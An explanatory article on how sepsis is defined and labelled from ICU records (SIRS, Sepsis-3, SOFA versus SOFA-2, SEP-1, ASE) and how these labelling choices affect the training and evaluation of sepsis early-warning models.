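# Sepsis early-warning models in intensive care: how patients are labelled and selected, and how far the predictions can be trusted

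## What are sepsis and an early-warning model?

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated response to infection. In a person with pneumonia, for example, the body's response to the infection can injure its own organs. Blood pressure may fall, the kidneys may stop clearing waste, and the lungs may take up too little oxygen. An early-warning model is a computer program that uses a hospital patient's measurements as they arrive to estimate how likely sepsis is in the next few hours. Developers usually build these models by machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in the records of past patients with and without sepsis. No test establishes which patients had sepsis, so researchers determine this afterwards from the records. Much of the disagreement over how good the models are stems from how researchers do this.

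### A syndrome without a test

The GBD 2021 Global Sepsis Collaborators (2025), in *Global, regional, and national sepsis incidence and mortality, 1990–2021*, estimated that there were 166 million sepsis cases and 21.4 million sepsis-related deaths worldwide in 2021, or 31.5% of all deaths. The group extrapolated these figures from death certificates, hospital records and tissue samples, and the plausible range for cases is 135 to 201 million. Shao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Early prediction of sepsis in the ICU*, still quote a much lower figure of 48.9 million cases a year. COVID-19 explains some of the gap, but differences in method probably explain a good deal of it too.

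Sepsis is treated with antibiotics, intravenous fluid, drugs that raise blood pressure (vasopressors) and, if there is an abscess or similar source, drainage or removal of it. The argument for a warning system is that it could let clinicians start treatment sooner. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), which issues international treatment guidelines, recommends antibiotics ideally within one hour of recognition for septic shock, the most dangerous form, and for probable or definite sepsis without shock. If sepsis is only possible and the patient is not in shock, the guideline suggests a rapid investigation first, then antibiotics within three hours if the concern persists. In CHEST Physician's *Updated sepsis guidelines balance rapid treatment initiation, antibiotic stewardship*, the guideline's lead author, Hallie Prescott, said, "the faster you can diagnose sepsis and initiate treatment,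 the better patients do". However, her panel rated the evidence for each of these time limits as very low certainty.

*Optimal timing of antibiotics administration for sepsis or septic shock* covers 15,317 emergency-department patients. Of those who received antibiotics within an hour, 35.9% died in hospital, compared with 47.4% of those who waited longer. After adjustment for severity of illness and other differences, the hazard of death was only about 6% lower in the early group, which suggests that most of the raw gap came from differences between the patients. A review of 42 articles, *Timing of antibiotic initiation in sepsis and neutropenic fever*, lists eight in which delay was associated with higher mortality only at certain cut-offs or in certain groups. One of the eight found higher mortality when antibiotics were given after doctors had recognised shock, but no further increase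 with each additional hour of delay. Speed probably matters, but nobody has established how much an extra hour of warning helps.

A blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, helps doctors confirm a heart attack, but sepsis has no comparable test. Laboratory cultures, which try to grow the microbe from blood or another sample, are slow and often grow nothing. *Comparison of serial pancreatic stone protein, C-reactive protein and procalcitonin* (Jaiswal, Krishnareddy and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 22,625 patients with sepsis or septic shock, of whom only 40.1% had a positive culture. Jaiswal, Krishnareddy and colleagues measured these three blood markers in 272 patients who entered intensive care in the United Arab Emirates with suspected infection or sepsis. They graded each marker by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the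 condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). For separating infected from uninfected patients, C-reactive protein reached 0.77 and procalcitonin 0.75. Among the 207 infected patients, no marker exceeded 0.58 for separating those with sepsis from those without.

For that comparison, Jaiswal and colleagues based the reference diagnosis of sepsis on the treating clinicians' judgement of infection, backed by inflammatory signs or cultures, and on a score of organ dysfunction. Researchers therefore have to judge a new sepsis test against the same imperfect criteria it is supposed to improve on. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign calls sepsis a clinical diagnosis, which no single biomarker or test should rule in or out.

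### From inflammation to organ dysfunction

The criteria have changed over time. In 1991 a consensus conference defined sepsis as infection together with the systemic inflammatory response syndrome (SIRS), meaning at least two of these four signs:

- a temperature above 38°C or below 36°C
- a heart rate above 90 beats a minute
- more than 20 breaths a minute, or a low level of carbon dioxide in the blood
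- an abnormally high or low white blood cell count, or many immature white cells

The conference used "severe sepsis" for cases with organ dysfunction and "septic shock" for low blood pressure that persisted despite fluids. In 2001, a task force expanded the list of diagnostic signs but offered no alternative definition because it lacked the evidence to support one.

Fever and a fast pulse are normal and often useful reactions to infection, injury or surgery. Singer, Deutschman and colleagues (2016) objected in *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* that many hospital patients meet the SIRS criteria without ever developing an infection. The criteria also miss some gravely ill patients. Of the patients admitted to intensive care in Australia and New Zealand with infection and new organ failure, one in eight met fewer than two of the criteria.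 Replying to a reader's comment on the paper, Singer added that he had never heard a colleague at the bedside say "severe sepsis". Doctors just said "septic", which the old rule applied to anyone with a suspected infection and SIRS, however well they were.

The 19 specialists on the Sepsis-3 task force therefore dropped SIRS from the definition and put organ dysfunction at its centre, which made "severe sepsis" redundant. They also separated the definition, which states what the illness is, from the clinical criteria, which a doctor or a computer can check. No available measurement captures a "dysregulated response", so the task force chose a proxy: suspected infection plus a rise of at least 2 points in the SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment). SOFA grades six organ systems from 0 to 4 each: lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys. For example, a platelet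 count below 100,000 per microlitre scores 2 points, as does a creatinine level of 2.0 mg/dL, a sign of failing kidneys.

The task force had no true diagnosis to check candidate criteria against, so it judged them by how well they predicted the outcomes sepsis tends to cause. The supporting study identified 148,907 patients with suspected infection, those for whom staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics, among 1.3 million patient encounters at 12 hospitals in Pennsylvania. For the patients in intensive care, SOFA predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.74, better than SIRS. A rival organ score did slightly better, at 0.75, but few hospitals used it. Among hospital patients in general, those with a suspected infection and a SOFA score of 2 or more had about a 10% risk of death.

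This was a reasonable way to choose, and it showed that infected patients with a raised SOFA score are in danger. But the definition requires that the infection caused the organ dysfunction, and this method could not show that for any individual patient.

SOFA dates from 1996. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (Ranzani, Singer and colleagues, October 2025) revised it using data from 3.34 million intensive care encounters in nine countries. SOFA-2 keeps the six organ systems, revises the thresholds and accounts for newer forms of organ support. Its first-day score predicted death slightly better than the original's, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.77. Models published before SOFA-2 used the original version.

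### What is different in intensive care

A feverish patient whose kidneys begin to fail stands out on an ordinary ward, but less so in an intensive care unit (ICU), where organ failure is the usual reason for admission. *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2* (Ono, Uchino and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean first-day SOFA score of 5.64 across 134,528 adult admissions to Japanese ICUs. That is well above the 2 points required by Sepsis-3, which lets doctors assume a starting score of zero for anyone without known organ disease, although a mean doesn't show how many patients reached the threshold. Some points also record treatment, so a patient who needs norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, for an hour after heart surgery scores at least 3 for circulation alone, even without an infection.

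Antibiotics are nearly as common. On 13 September 2017, 70% of the adult patients in 1,150 centres across 88 countries were receiving at least one antibiotic, while 54% had a suspected or proven infection. Of all the patients, 28% were receiving at least one antibiotic purely as a precaution. Organ dysfunction and signs that someone suspects an infection, the two parts of the Sepsis-3 criteria, are therefore both common in an ICU, which makes a new case of sepsis harder to recognise there than on a ward.

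Intensive care data are plentiful, but some measurements are taken far more often than others. Bedside monitors produce a stream of heart rates and blood pressures, and the Japanese database stores data at one-minute intervals. Laboratory results are available only when someone orders a test, so a patient may have hundreds of pulse readings between two bilirubin measurements. Grigorescu, Azamfirei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* that developers have to align these measurements on a common timeline, remove faulty readings and deal with missing values before a model can use the data.

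### From measurements to an alert

Every hour, a typical model takes in the latest vital signs and laboratory results, the patient's age and perhaps current treatments. Where there is no new value, the software commonly carries the last one forward or fills in an estimate. A formula, which may be a simple weighted sum or a large neural network, turns these inputs into a score, usually between 0 and 1, for the risk of sepsis within a set period called the prediction horizon, such as the next 6 hours. When the score crosses a threshold set by the developers or the hospital, the system alerts a nurse or doctor.

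Suppose the threshold is 0.20 and a patient's score rises from 0.08 at two in the morning to 0.11 at three and 0.24 at four. The alert goes out at four, so if sepsis is later recorded as starting at nine, the lead time was five hours. A threshold of 0.10 would have triggered the alert an hour earlier, but it would also produce more alerts for patients who never develop sepsis. These false alarms can lead to unnecessary antibiotics, which breed resistant bacteria and can injure organs, and staff who hear too many alarms stop responding to them. *Impact of manual sepsis screening in hospitalized adult patients* lists this alarm fatigue as a drawback of automated screening, along with poor model performance and mixed evidence of benefit, although automated screening is one of the two most common ways hospitals look for sepsis.

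The program learns the formula from past cases, each labelled as sepsis or not, with an hour of onset if the label is sepsis. Reading thousands of charts by hand is slow, so researchers usually compute the labels with a rule that searches the stored records for such things as cultures, antibiotics and a rising SOFA score. During training, the program adjusts the formula to give high scores to the hours before a labelled onset and low scores to other hours. The developers then measure the finished model's accuracy on patients not used in training by counting how often its predictions match the labels.

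The same rule therefore labels the patients used to train the model and those used to test it, so the test does not reveal errors in the rule. For example, a patient may have an inflamed pancreas and no infection, but doctors send cultures and start antibiotics as a precaution while the patient's kidneys deteriorate. A rule of this kind may well label the case as sepsis, and the test then counts the model as correct each time it flags such a patient. Another patient may have an infection that nobody suspects, so the record shows no cultures or antibiotics. If the model raises an alert for that patient, the test counts it as a false alarm.

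Much of this work relies on four databases of anonymised records that researchers anywhere can apply to use. MIMIC-III holds ICU stays at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston from 2001 to 2012. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* uses MIMIC-IV, which covers the same hospital from 2008 to 2022. Because the two databases overlap, training a model on one and testing it on the other is not a fully independent test. The eICU database pools about 200,000 stays from more than 200 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015, and AmsterdamUMCdb contains about 23,000 admissions to a Dutch university hospital between 2003 and 2016. Old data stay in use for a long time; for example, Shao and colleagues built their 2026 model on MIMIC-III, whose most recent patients were in hospital about 14 years earlier.

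### Measures of performance

Two common measures describe a model at one chosen threshold. Sensitivity is the share of labelled sepsis cases that the model flags, and positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of its alerts that are labelled sepsis. A blood marker with a cut-off works like a very simple model. At the cut-off that Jaiswal and colleagues used in the Emirates, pancreatic stone protein flagged 86 of the 153 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 56%. It also flagged 20 of the 54 infected patients without sepsis, so 86 of its 106 flags were correct and the PPV was 81%. Flagging everybody would have given a PPV of 74%, because 74% of the whole group had sepsis. Where sepsis is rarer, the same test would have a far lower PPV.

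AUROC needs no threshold, because it measures only how well a model ranks patients. Papers report it in the abstract more often than any other figure. It compares one positive case with one negative case at a time, so it is unaffected by how many more negatives there are than positives, and a model with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) reflects this imbalance more. It summarises a curve that plots precision (another word for PPV) against recall (another word for sensitivity) at every possible threshold. Guessing gives an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of positive cases, which is 0.74 in the Emirates example but 0.05 where one case in twenty is positive. An AUPRC of 0.30 would therefore be much worse than guessing in the first setting but much better in the second.

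A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match how often labelled sepsis occurs. Of 100 patients given a risk of 0.20, for example, about 20 go on to develop it. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. If every score were halved, the order of the patients, the AUROC and the AUPRC would stay the same, but a hospital that kept its threshold at 0.20 would get alerts only for patients whose original score was 0.40 or more.

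## How is sepsis identified from records afterwards?

*Assessment of Clinical Criteria for Sepsis* (Seymour, Liu and colleagues, 2016), the Pennsylvania study behind the task force's choice of SOFA, turned the Sepsis-3 criteria into a rule that a program can apply to stored records. Researchers who build warning models commonly start from this rule, but it leaves open several choices that can determine whether a patient counts as septic.

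### The rule step by step

Doctors who suspect an infection usually send a sample of blood, urine or another body fluid for culture and order antibiotics. Either can happen for other reasons, so the program looks for both, close together. If the antibiotic came first, staff must have taken the culture within the next 24 hours. If the culture came first, the antibiotic must follow within 72 hours. The program dates the suspicion of infection to the earlier of the two.

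The program then looks for organ dysfunction in a window around that time, commonly from 48 hours before to 24 hours after. Seymour and colleagues made the window this wide because organs can begin to fail before, when or after clinicians recognise an infection, and because hospitals differ in how they record results. If the SOFA score rises by at least 2 points within the window, the program labels the patient septic.

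This table gives the points for each organ in the original score, as Singer and colleagues set them out. An organ that meets none of the thresholds scores 0.

| Organ system | Measurement | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | Oxygen ratio (PaO2/FiO2), mm Hg | below 400 | below 300 | below 200, with breathing support | below 100, with breathing support |
| Blood clotting | Platelets, thousands per microlitre | below 150 | below 100 | below 50 | below 20 |
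| Liver | Bilirubin, mg/dL | 1.2–1.9 | 2.0–5.9 | 6.0–11.9 | above 12.0 |
| Circulation | Mean arterial pressure, or drug dose in micrograms per kg per minute | pressure below 70 mm Hg | dopamine below 5, or any dobutamine | dopamine 5.1–15, or epinephrine or norepinephrine up to 0.1 | dopamine above 15, or epinephrine or norepinephrine above 0.1 |
| Brain | Glasgow Coma Scale | 13–14 | 10–12 | 6–9 | below 6 |
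| Kidneys | Creatinine, mg/dL, or urine per day | 1.2–1.9 | 2.0–3.4 | 3.5–4.9, or urine below 500 mL | above 5.0, or urine below 200 mL |

The oxygen ratio is the pressure of oxygen in arterial blood divided by the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes, so a low ratio means the lungs are transferring oxygen poorly. The Glasgow Coma Scale runs from 15 for a fully alert patient to 3 for one who does not respond at all.

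The 2 points can come from one organ or from two. For example, a patient's platelets might fall from 155,000 to 145,000 while creatinine rises from 1.1 to 1.2 mg/dL. Each change crosses a threshold and adds a point, so together they satisfy the organ part of the rule, even though neither would alarm most doctors.

### A worked patient

A patient enters intensive care with a SOFA score of 3, which reaches 5 at hour 10. Doctors start an antibiotic at hour 14 and take a blood culture at hour 20, and a nurse gives a second dose of the antibiotic at hour 22. The culture came six hours after the first dose, well inside the 24-hour limit, so the program dates the suspicion of infection to hour 14. The window reaches back past the patient's admission and forward to hour 38. The rise from 3 to 5 falls inside it, and the program labels the patient septic. (Whether the sepsis began at hour 10 or hour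 14 depends on a separate convention for onset.)

If the culture were instead taken at hour 40 and everything else stayed the same, it would come 26 hours after the antibiotic started, two hours too late. The program would find no suspected infection and so no sepsis, although the patient's organs failed in the same way and the doctors gave the same drug.

Even that result depends on how the program handles repeat doses. Seymour and colleagues count from the time the antibiotic was started. A program that treats every dose as a new event would pair the dose at hour 22 with the culture taken 18 hours later, date the suspicion of infection to hour 22, and label the patient septic.

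Finally, if the culture is again at hour 20 but every patient is assumed to start from a SOFA score of zero, the 3 points at admission already count as a rise of 3. The patient is then labelled septic on arrival, ten hours before the record shows any deterioration.

### Death as the test of the criteria

Seymour and colleagues had no independent diagnosis to check the rule against, so they accepted the group of patients with suspected infection and tested which score best identified those who later died in hospital. A secondary analysis used the broader outcome of death or a stay of at least three days in intensive care.

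Researchers developing new sepsis criteria first estimated each patient's risk of death from age, sex, race and chronic illness, then sorted the patients into ten bands of risk. Within each band, they compared death rates between patients with at least 2 points on a score and those with fewer. Among 7,932 ICU patients whose data had not been used to develop the criteria, the death rate was 3 to 11 times as high for those with at least 2 SOFA points, depending on the band. For the older SIRS criteria, the ratio was 1 to 2.

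That favours SOFA over SIRS, but a threshold of 2 SOFA points does little to distinguish between ICU patients. In the same group, 91% of patients reached it, including 98% of those who died and about 90% of those who survived.

SOFA also predicts death in patients without suspected infection. Centner, Schoettler and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of different consensus definition criteria on sepsis diagnosis*, studied 791 patients in a surgical ICU in Mannheim, Germany, 422 of whom had no suspected infection. For these 422, they chose comparison times with a distribution similar to that of the other patients' infection times. SOFA predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.75 in patients with suspected infection and 0.85 in those without. The score measures how ill somebody is, whatever the cause, so the rule relies on the suspicion of infection to single out sepsis.

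### Which baseline?

The rule requires a rise in SOFA, so it needs a baseline. The two papers that introduced Sepsis-3 describe this slightly differently. Singer and colleagues require an acute change of 2 points or more as a consequence of the infection, and allow a baseline of zero for anyone not known to have organ dysfunction already. Seymour and colleagues mainly analysed the highest total SOFA score in the window, and describe the task force's criterion as a score of 2 or more. The two versions agree only for patients whose true baseline is zero.

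After the main study, Seymour and colleagues analysed the change in score at the task force's request. In intensive care, the change predicted death with an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.74 for the total score. Predicting death better doesn't make the total a better criterion for sepsis, because a patient with long-standing kidney and liver disease has a high total and a high risk of death even on a day with no new illness.

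The choice between the total score and the change in score matters a great deal in an ICU. In Mannheim, a total of 2 or more labelled 99% of the infected patients septic, while a change of 2 or more labelled 77%. Among uninfected patients, 88% met the total-score threshold and 58% met the change threshold. With the total score, then, the organ part of the rule excluded almost nobody with a suspected infection.

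Researchers have used at least four kinds of baseline:

- **Zero for everyone.** This needs no earlier data, but it counts chronic organ disease as new.
- **The patient's condition before the illness.** *Correlation of clinical sepsis definitions with microbiological characteristics* takes the best values from the three months before the patient entered the study, with zero for anything missing. *A surveillance method to identify patients with sepsis from electronic health records*, a study from Hong Kong, estimates a score from before the hospital stay. This is the closest to what the definition asks for, but it requires earlier records, which many patients do not have.
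- **The first score in the ICU.** This counts only deterioration after admission, so it misses patients whose organs had already failed because of an infection when they arrived.
- **The running minimum.** The program subtracts the lowest score so far in the window from the current one.

The example patient gets the same label from the last two, because the score started at 3 and only went up. Suppose instead that the score was 5 at admission, fell to 3 at hour 6 and returned to 5 at hour 10. The score at hour 10 is no higher than the first score, but it is 2 points above the running minimum, so a program that measures from the running minimum labels the patient septic.

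The running minimum suits patients who arrive from surgery on a ventilator and vasopressors, begin to recover and then get worse, because a new infection is then a real possibility. However, the minimum can only go down, so one unusually good set of readings can make a return to the patient's ordinary state look like new organ failure. This is more likely with a longer window.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis*, describe using a running minimum as the baseline, but also assuming a baseline of zero for patients without known organ dysfunction. The two rules would put the worked patient's sepsis at different hours. A patient whose score stayed at 3 throughout would be labelled septic with a baseline of zero but not with a running minimum. With the original SOFA score, their program labelled 49% of ICU patients with suspected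 infection as septic, far below the 91% in Pennsylvania who had a total of 2 or more, so the running minimum probably determined most of the labels.

### Missing measurements

A complete SOFA score needs an arterial blood sample, several laboratory tests and an assessment of consciousness, and few patients have all of these at any one time. Seymour and colleagues found that, outside intensive care, 62% of cases had no bilirubin result near the time of suspected infection and 74% had no oxygen ratio. ICU records were more complete but still had gaps.

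The usual approach is to treat a missing measurement as normal, which gives that organ 0 points, because doctors tend to order a test when they expect something to be wrong. For SOFA-2, Ranzani and colleagues recommend scoring missing values as 0 on the first day and carrying the last result forward after that, because an unrepeated test suggests that the patient is stable. They say more elaborate statistical estimates may be preferable in research.

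Leaving out patients with missing data would be worse, because it would leave only a small and unusually sick minority. In the five groups of ICU patients for whom Ranzani and colleagues could calculate a total, only 116,481 of about a million patients (12%) had complete data. Of these, 19.3% died in the ICU, compared with 9.5% of the whole million.

Teams that accurately report using Sepsis-3 on MIMIC-III can still label patients differently. Johnson (2018) published code that builds labels in MIMIC-III from Sepsis-3 and other definitions, so anyone can rerun it. *MGP-AttTCN*, a 2021 paper on a neural network that predicts sepsis, also labels MIMIC-III patients by Sepsis-3 and draws partly on code from an earlier team. The earlier team calculated no total SOFA score when any component was missing, whereas *MGP-AttTCN* scores the missing component as 0. Under the earlier method, a patient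 without a bilirubin test cannot receive a label, however badly the kidneys are failing.

A program that scores missing measurements as normal and looks for a rise in the score can record long-standing organ dysfunction as new. For example, if a patient's bilirubin is first measured at hour 12 and is 4.0 mg/dL, the liver score jumps from 0 to 2. The program records new organ dysfunction at the time of the test, although the bilirubin may have been at that level for weeks.

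Alrawashdeh, Klompas and Rhee (2023), in *The Impact of Common Variations in SOFA Score Calculations on Sepsis Surveillance*, compared ways of filling in missing values across 1,064,498 admissions to five Massachusetts hospitals. They used normal values, the average of the neighbouring days' worst values, or the last result carried forward. The choice had little effect on how much sepsis they found.

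Replacing the oxygen ratio did have an effect. When there was no arterial blood sample, the researchers used the reading from a pulse oximeter, a finger clip that estimates oxygen saturation through the skin and is less accurate in people with darker skin. The incidence of sepsis rose from 14.2% to 19.7%, and mortality among the patients labelled septic fell from 10.1% to 7.8%, so the substitution evidently added many patients who were less ill. These figures cover whole hospitals, and the effect may well be smaller in intensive care, where arterial samples are more common.

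### Which antibiotics and cultures count?

Seymour and colleagues accepted oral or injected antibiotics and cultures of any body fluid, so antibiotic tablets and a urine culture could count as a suspected infection. *MGP-AttTCN* requires a blood culture and broad-spectrum antibiotics, which act against many kinds of bacteria. This stricter rule leaves out many minor infections, but it also leaves out a patient with severe pneumonia whose doctors cultured only sputum.

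Preventive antibiotics are harder to exclude. Surgeons routinely give them around an operation, and they are common in intensive care generally. Seymour and colleagues excluded them from their rule, but doctors do not always record why they prescribed a drug. Researchers therefore often infer the reason from how long the treatment lasted.

The least strict test of this kind requires a second dose of antibiotics. Seymour and colleagues used the term "presumed infection" for patients who received at least two doses within 96 hours of the suspicion of infection. Of all their patients with suspected infection, 76% met this condition. In the ICU 93% did, so the test excludes few patients there, and preventive treatment can also involve more than one dose. Alrawashdeh and colleagues required at least three days of antibiotics. *Correlation of clinical sepsis definitions with microbiological characteristics*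 requires broad-spectrum antibiotics that begin within 48 hours of a blood culture and continue for at least four days.

The patient in the worked example passes the two-dose test because of the dose at hour 22. If the doctors stopped treatment after that dose, the patient fails both of the longer tests and is no longer counted as septic. A longer course is better evidence that the doctors continued to believe the patient had an infection. But a patient who dies of sepsis on the second day cannot complete a three-day course, so a rule that requires a longer course needs an exception for early deaths, or it will miss some of the most severe cases.

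Some records lack usable culture data. In the eICU database, only 22 of 208 hospitals supplied microbiology results electronically. Zhu and colleagues therefore identified infection there from diagnosis codes together with antibiotics, but kept the usual rule for MIMIC-IV and the Amsterdam database. They tested the substitute in MIMIC-IV, which has both kinds of data, and found that 88.2% of the patients labelled septic this way also met the usual definition. That is reassuring about false labels, but it does not show how many patients with a culture and antibiotics the codes would have missed.

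### What SOFA-2 changes

Ranzani and colleagues designed SOFA-2 to describe organ dysfunction in ICU patients generally. *Validation of SOFA-2 score in sepsis and exploration of its extension*, from January 2026, notes that the original work did not specifically evaluate the score in patients with sepsis. Using SOFA-2 in the Sepsis-3 rule changes which patients are labelled as having sepsis, even though the rule's wording stays the same.

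In May 2026, Zhu and colleagues applied the Sepsis-3 rule to 74,615 adults with suspected infection within 72 hours of ICU admission, once using the original SOFA score and once using SOFA-2. The results agreed for 89.6% of the patients. Another 6.8% were labelled septic only with SOFA-2, and 3.5% only with the original score.

The agreement is lower when the 44% of patients whom neither version labelled are excluded. Of the 41,450 patients labelled septic by at least one version, 81% were labelled by both. SOFA-2 labelled 38,804 patients and the original score 36,347, a difference of about 7%. Among patients labelled by both, 61% met the criterion in the same hour, 23% met it earlier with SOFA-2, and 16% met it earlier with the original score.

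The **lungs** contributed to between 43% and 62% of the cases that only SOFA-2 labelled, depending on the database. SOFA-2 allows a pulse oximeter reading when there is no arterial sample, and it counts high-flow nasal oxygen and mask ventilation as breathing support. For example, a patient on high-flow oxygen with a saturation of 94% while breathing 50% oxygen has a ratio of 188 (94 divided by 0.5), which scores 3 points under SOFA-2. A program using the original score would usually give this patient 0 if it found no arterial sample.

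SOFA-2 is also stricter in some respects. It gives the first lung point at a PaO2/FiO2 ratio of 300 or less instead of below 400, and the second at 225 or less instead of below 300. If a patient's ratio falls from 420 to 280, the original score rises by 2 and SOFA-2 by only 1, so the patient reaches the 2-point threshold for a sepsis label only under the original score.

Zhu and colleagues give a different explanation for the cases that only the original score labelled, but it does not fit the published criteria. They write that patients could get 3 or 4 lung points on the original score for a poor oxygen ratio alone, whereas SOFA-2 requires breathing support for 3 points or more. But the original table also requires support for those points. MDCalc, an online calculator for clinicians, likewise gives an unventilated patient with a ratio below 200 only 2 points. If the team's program gave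 such patients 3 or 4, some of the disagreement came from their code rather than from the change in scores.

For the **kidneys**, SOFA-2 scores urine output relative to body weight and over shorter periods than the original SOFA score. Assuming normal creatinine, a 100 kg patient who passes 45 mL an hour for 12 hours gets 2 points under SOFA-2, because this is less than 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour. The original score gives 0, because that rate amounts to over a litre a day, far above its 500 mL limit. A 40 kg patient with normal creatinine who steadily passes 490 mL a day gets 3 points under the original and 0 under SOFA-2. SOFA-2 also gives 4 points to patients who need dialysis for kidney failure. The original score has no entry for dialysis, which lowers creatinine and can therefore make failing kidneys look better.

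For the **circulation**, the two scores differ mainly in how many points they give for a low dose of norepinephrine. A dose of up to 0.1 micrograms per kg per minute scores 3 in the original SOFA and 2 in SOFA-2. If a patient already scores 1 for low blood pressure and then starts on a low dose, their score rises by 2 points under the original but by 1 under SOFA-2. This probably explains many of the cases that only the original score labelled. In that group, 54% to 74% of the patients on norepinephrine were receiving a low dose.

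Ranzani and colleagues compared the scores of 289,000 eICU patients and found that the SOFA-2 total was lower than the original in 40% and higher in only 11%. Yet in the study by Zhu and colleagues, more patients met the definition of sepsis with SOFA-2, because the label depends on how much the score rises over a few days rather than its level.

The death rates do not show which version is right. Of the patients labelled by both versions, 15.6% died in the ICU, compared with 9.2% of those labelled only by SOFA-2, 8.3% of those labelled only by the original and 6.7% of those labelled by neither. Each version therefore identifies some patients at moderately higher risk whom the other misses. In the Amsterdam data alone, however, neither of these groups had a significantly higher death rate than the unlabelled patients.

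Ono and colleagues found something similar in Japanese ICUs. Among patients with the same SOFA-2 total, 9.0% died in the ICU if their original SOFA score was at least 2 points higher, and 5.0% if it was at least 2 points lower. When they matched patients on the original score instead, those with the higher SOFA-2 total died more often. Each score evidently contains information about severity that the other lacks.

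Sepsis-3 was still the current definition of sepsis in adults in May 2026. The *Sepsis Definitions* page of SCCM, the American-based society that convened the task force with its European counterpart, still listed the 2016 criteria as the latest for adults, and its only newer criteria, from January 2024, are for children. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign's guideline of March 2026 also kept to organ dysfunction due to infection. The requirement for a 2-point rise therefore predates SOFA-2, and a 2-point rise on the new scale may not mark the same degree of illness as on the old one. Zhu and colleagues advise calculating both scores until experts have agreed and validated new criteria. If a model is trained on labels from one version and tested on labels from the other, the labels will differ for about one in ten ICU patients with suspected infection.

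## Do the definitions agree with each other and with doctors?

Sepsis-3 is one of several ways to find sepsis patients in hospital records. American researchers and officials also use billing codes, a Medicare quality measure called SEP-1 and a surveillance definition called the Adult Sepsis Event (ASE). When researchers apply these methods to the same patients, they get groups of different sizes with different death rates. Doctors who read the full records often disagree with the labels, and they also disagree with one another.

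### What each definition was made for

After a hospital stay, coders translate the doctors' notes into diagnosis codes, which insurers use to set payment. Researchers search these codes for sepsis in two ways. In an explicit search, they look for the codes for severe sepsis and septic shock. In an implicit search, often called the Angus method, they also count patients who have one code for an infection and one for organ dysfunction, even if the two happened on different days. Codes are easy to obtain, but they do not record the hour of onset, which is needed to label a model's training data.

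Coding habits also change over time. *Incidence and Trends of Sepsis in US Hospitals* (Rhee, Dantes and colleagues, 2017) compared explicit codes with clinical data for 2009 to 2014. The share of patients with a sepsis code rose by about 10% a year, while the share with clinical signs of sepsis hardly changed. Deaths also fell faster among the coded patients, probably because hospitals had begun recognising and coding milder cases. *Sepsis in silico*, a 2025 review, notes that codes for the infections that usually cause sepsis did not increase over the same period, and suggests that financial incentives may have contributed. Coding also differs between hospitals. *Variation in identifying sepsis and organ dysfunction* checked the codes against clinical data for 4.3 million stays at 193 American hospitals and found that the codes had low sensitivity.

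In March 2026 the US National Center for Health Statistics proposed revising about 40 sepsis codes to match Sepsis-3 and deleting the code for severe sepsis, as Archibald (2026) reported in *NCHS Considers ICD-10-CM Changes to Embrace Sepsis-3 Criteria*. The agency had dropped a similar plan after negative comments in 2019, and it did not expect to finalise the new one before 2027. If the new plan goes ahead, sepsis codes will have different meanings in records made before and after the change.

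Medicare uses SEP-1 to check whether hospitals treat severe sepsis promptly and completely. Hospitals find possible cases through billing codes, and staff then review the charts. SEP-1 still relies on the SIRS signs that Sepsis-3 abandoned. To reproduce the SEP-1 case definition from electronic records, *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management* looked for a blood culture order and at least two SIRS signs in the first 24 hours. Its fever threshold was 38.3°C (100.9°F), slightly above the 38°C of the 1991 definition.

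Medicare has drafted an electronic version of the measure. In Healio's *Changes to SEP-1 sepsis management bundle spark concern among experts* (2023), specialists supported the electronic version but asked Medicare to remove the SIRS criteria, which they said could encourage doctors to give antibiotics to uninfected patients. They also wanted Medicare to stop using diagnosis codes and to align the measure with ASE.

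The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) funded the work behind ASE to count sepsis consistently across hospitals and years. To meet the definition, a patient must have a blood culture and at least four days of new antibiotics, starting within two days of the culture and including at least one intravenous drug. The patient must also have one sign of organ dysfunction within two days of the culture. The four-day rule is meant to screen out precautionary treatment. It doesn't apply to patients who die or leave for a hospice or another hospital sooner.

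Rhee and colleagues chose the organ thresholds to correspond roughly to a 2-point rise in SOFA. They left out the Glasgow Coma Scale, which many hospitals record inconsistently or not at all, and vital signs, which are prone to brief swings and measurement errors. They added lactate, which is not part of SOFA and builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. Doctors were ordering more lactate tests each year, so sepsis appeared to increase by 3.5% a year when the definition included lactate. Without lactate, the increase was 0.6% a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change.

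ASE also identifies failure of the circulation and lungs mainly by checking whether a patient has started on a vasopressor or ventilator. *The future of healthcare-associated infection surveillance*, a 2025 review, objects that this favours patients who have access to intensive care and are candidates for aggressive treatment. The objection probably matters less inside an ICU, but even there some patients decline a ventilator. The CDC is still building on ASE. Its *Adult Community-Onset (CO) Sepsis Standardized Mortality Ratio (SMR)* describes a measure for 2026 that uses ASE to find patients who arrived with sepsis, then compares how many died or went to a hospice with the number a statistical model predicted.

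Chart review is the usual way to check all these methods. Doctors read the notes, scans and test results, decide whether the patient had an infection, and judge whether it caused the organ dysfunction. No automatic method directly tests whether the infection was the cause.

| Definition | Main purpose | Evidence of infection | Evidence of organ dysfunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3, applied to records | Research and clinical care | A culture and antibiotics close together | SOFA rise of at least 2 points |
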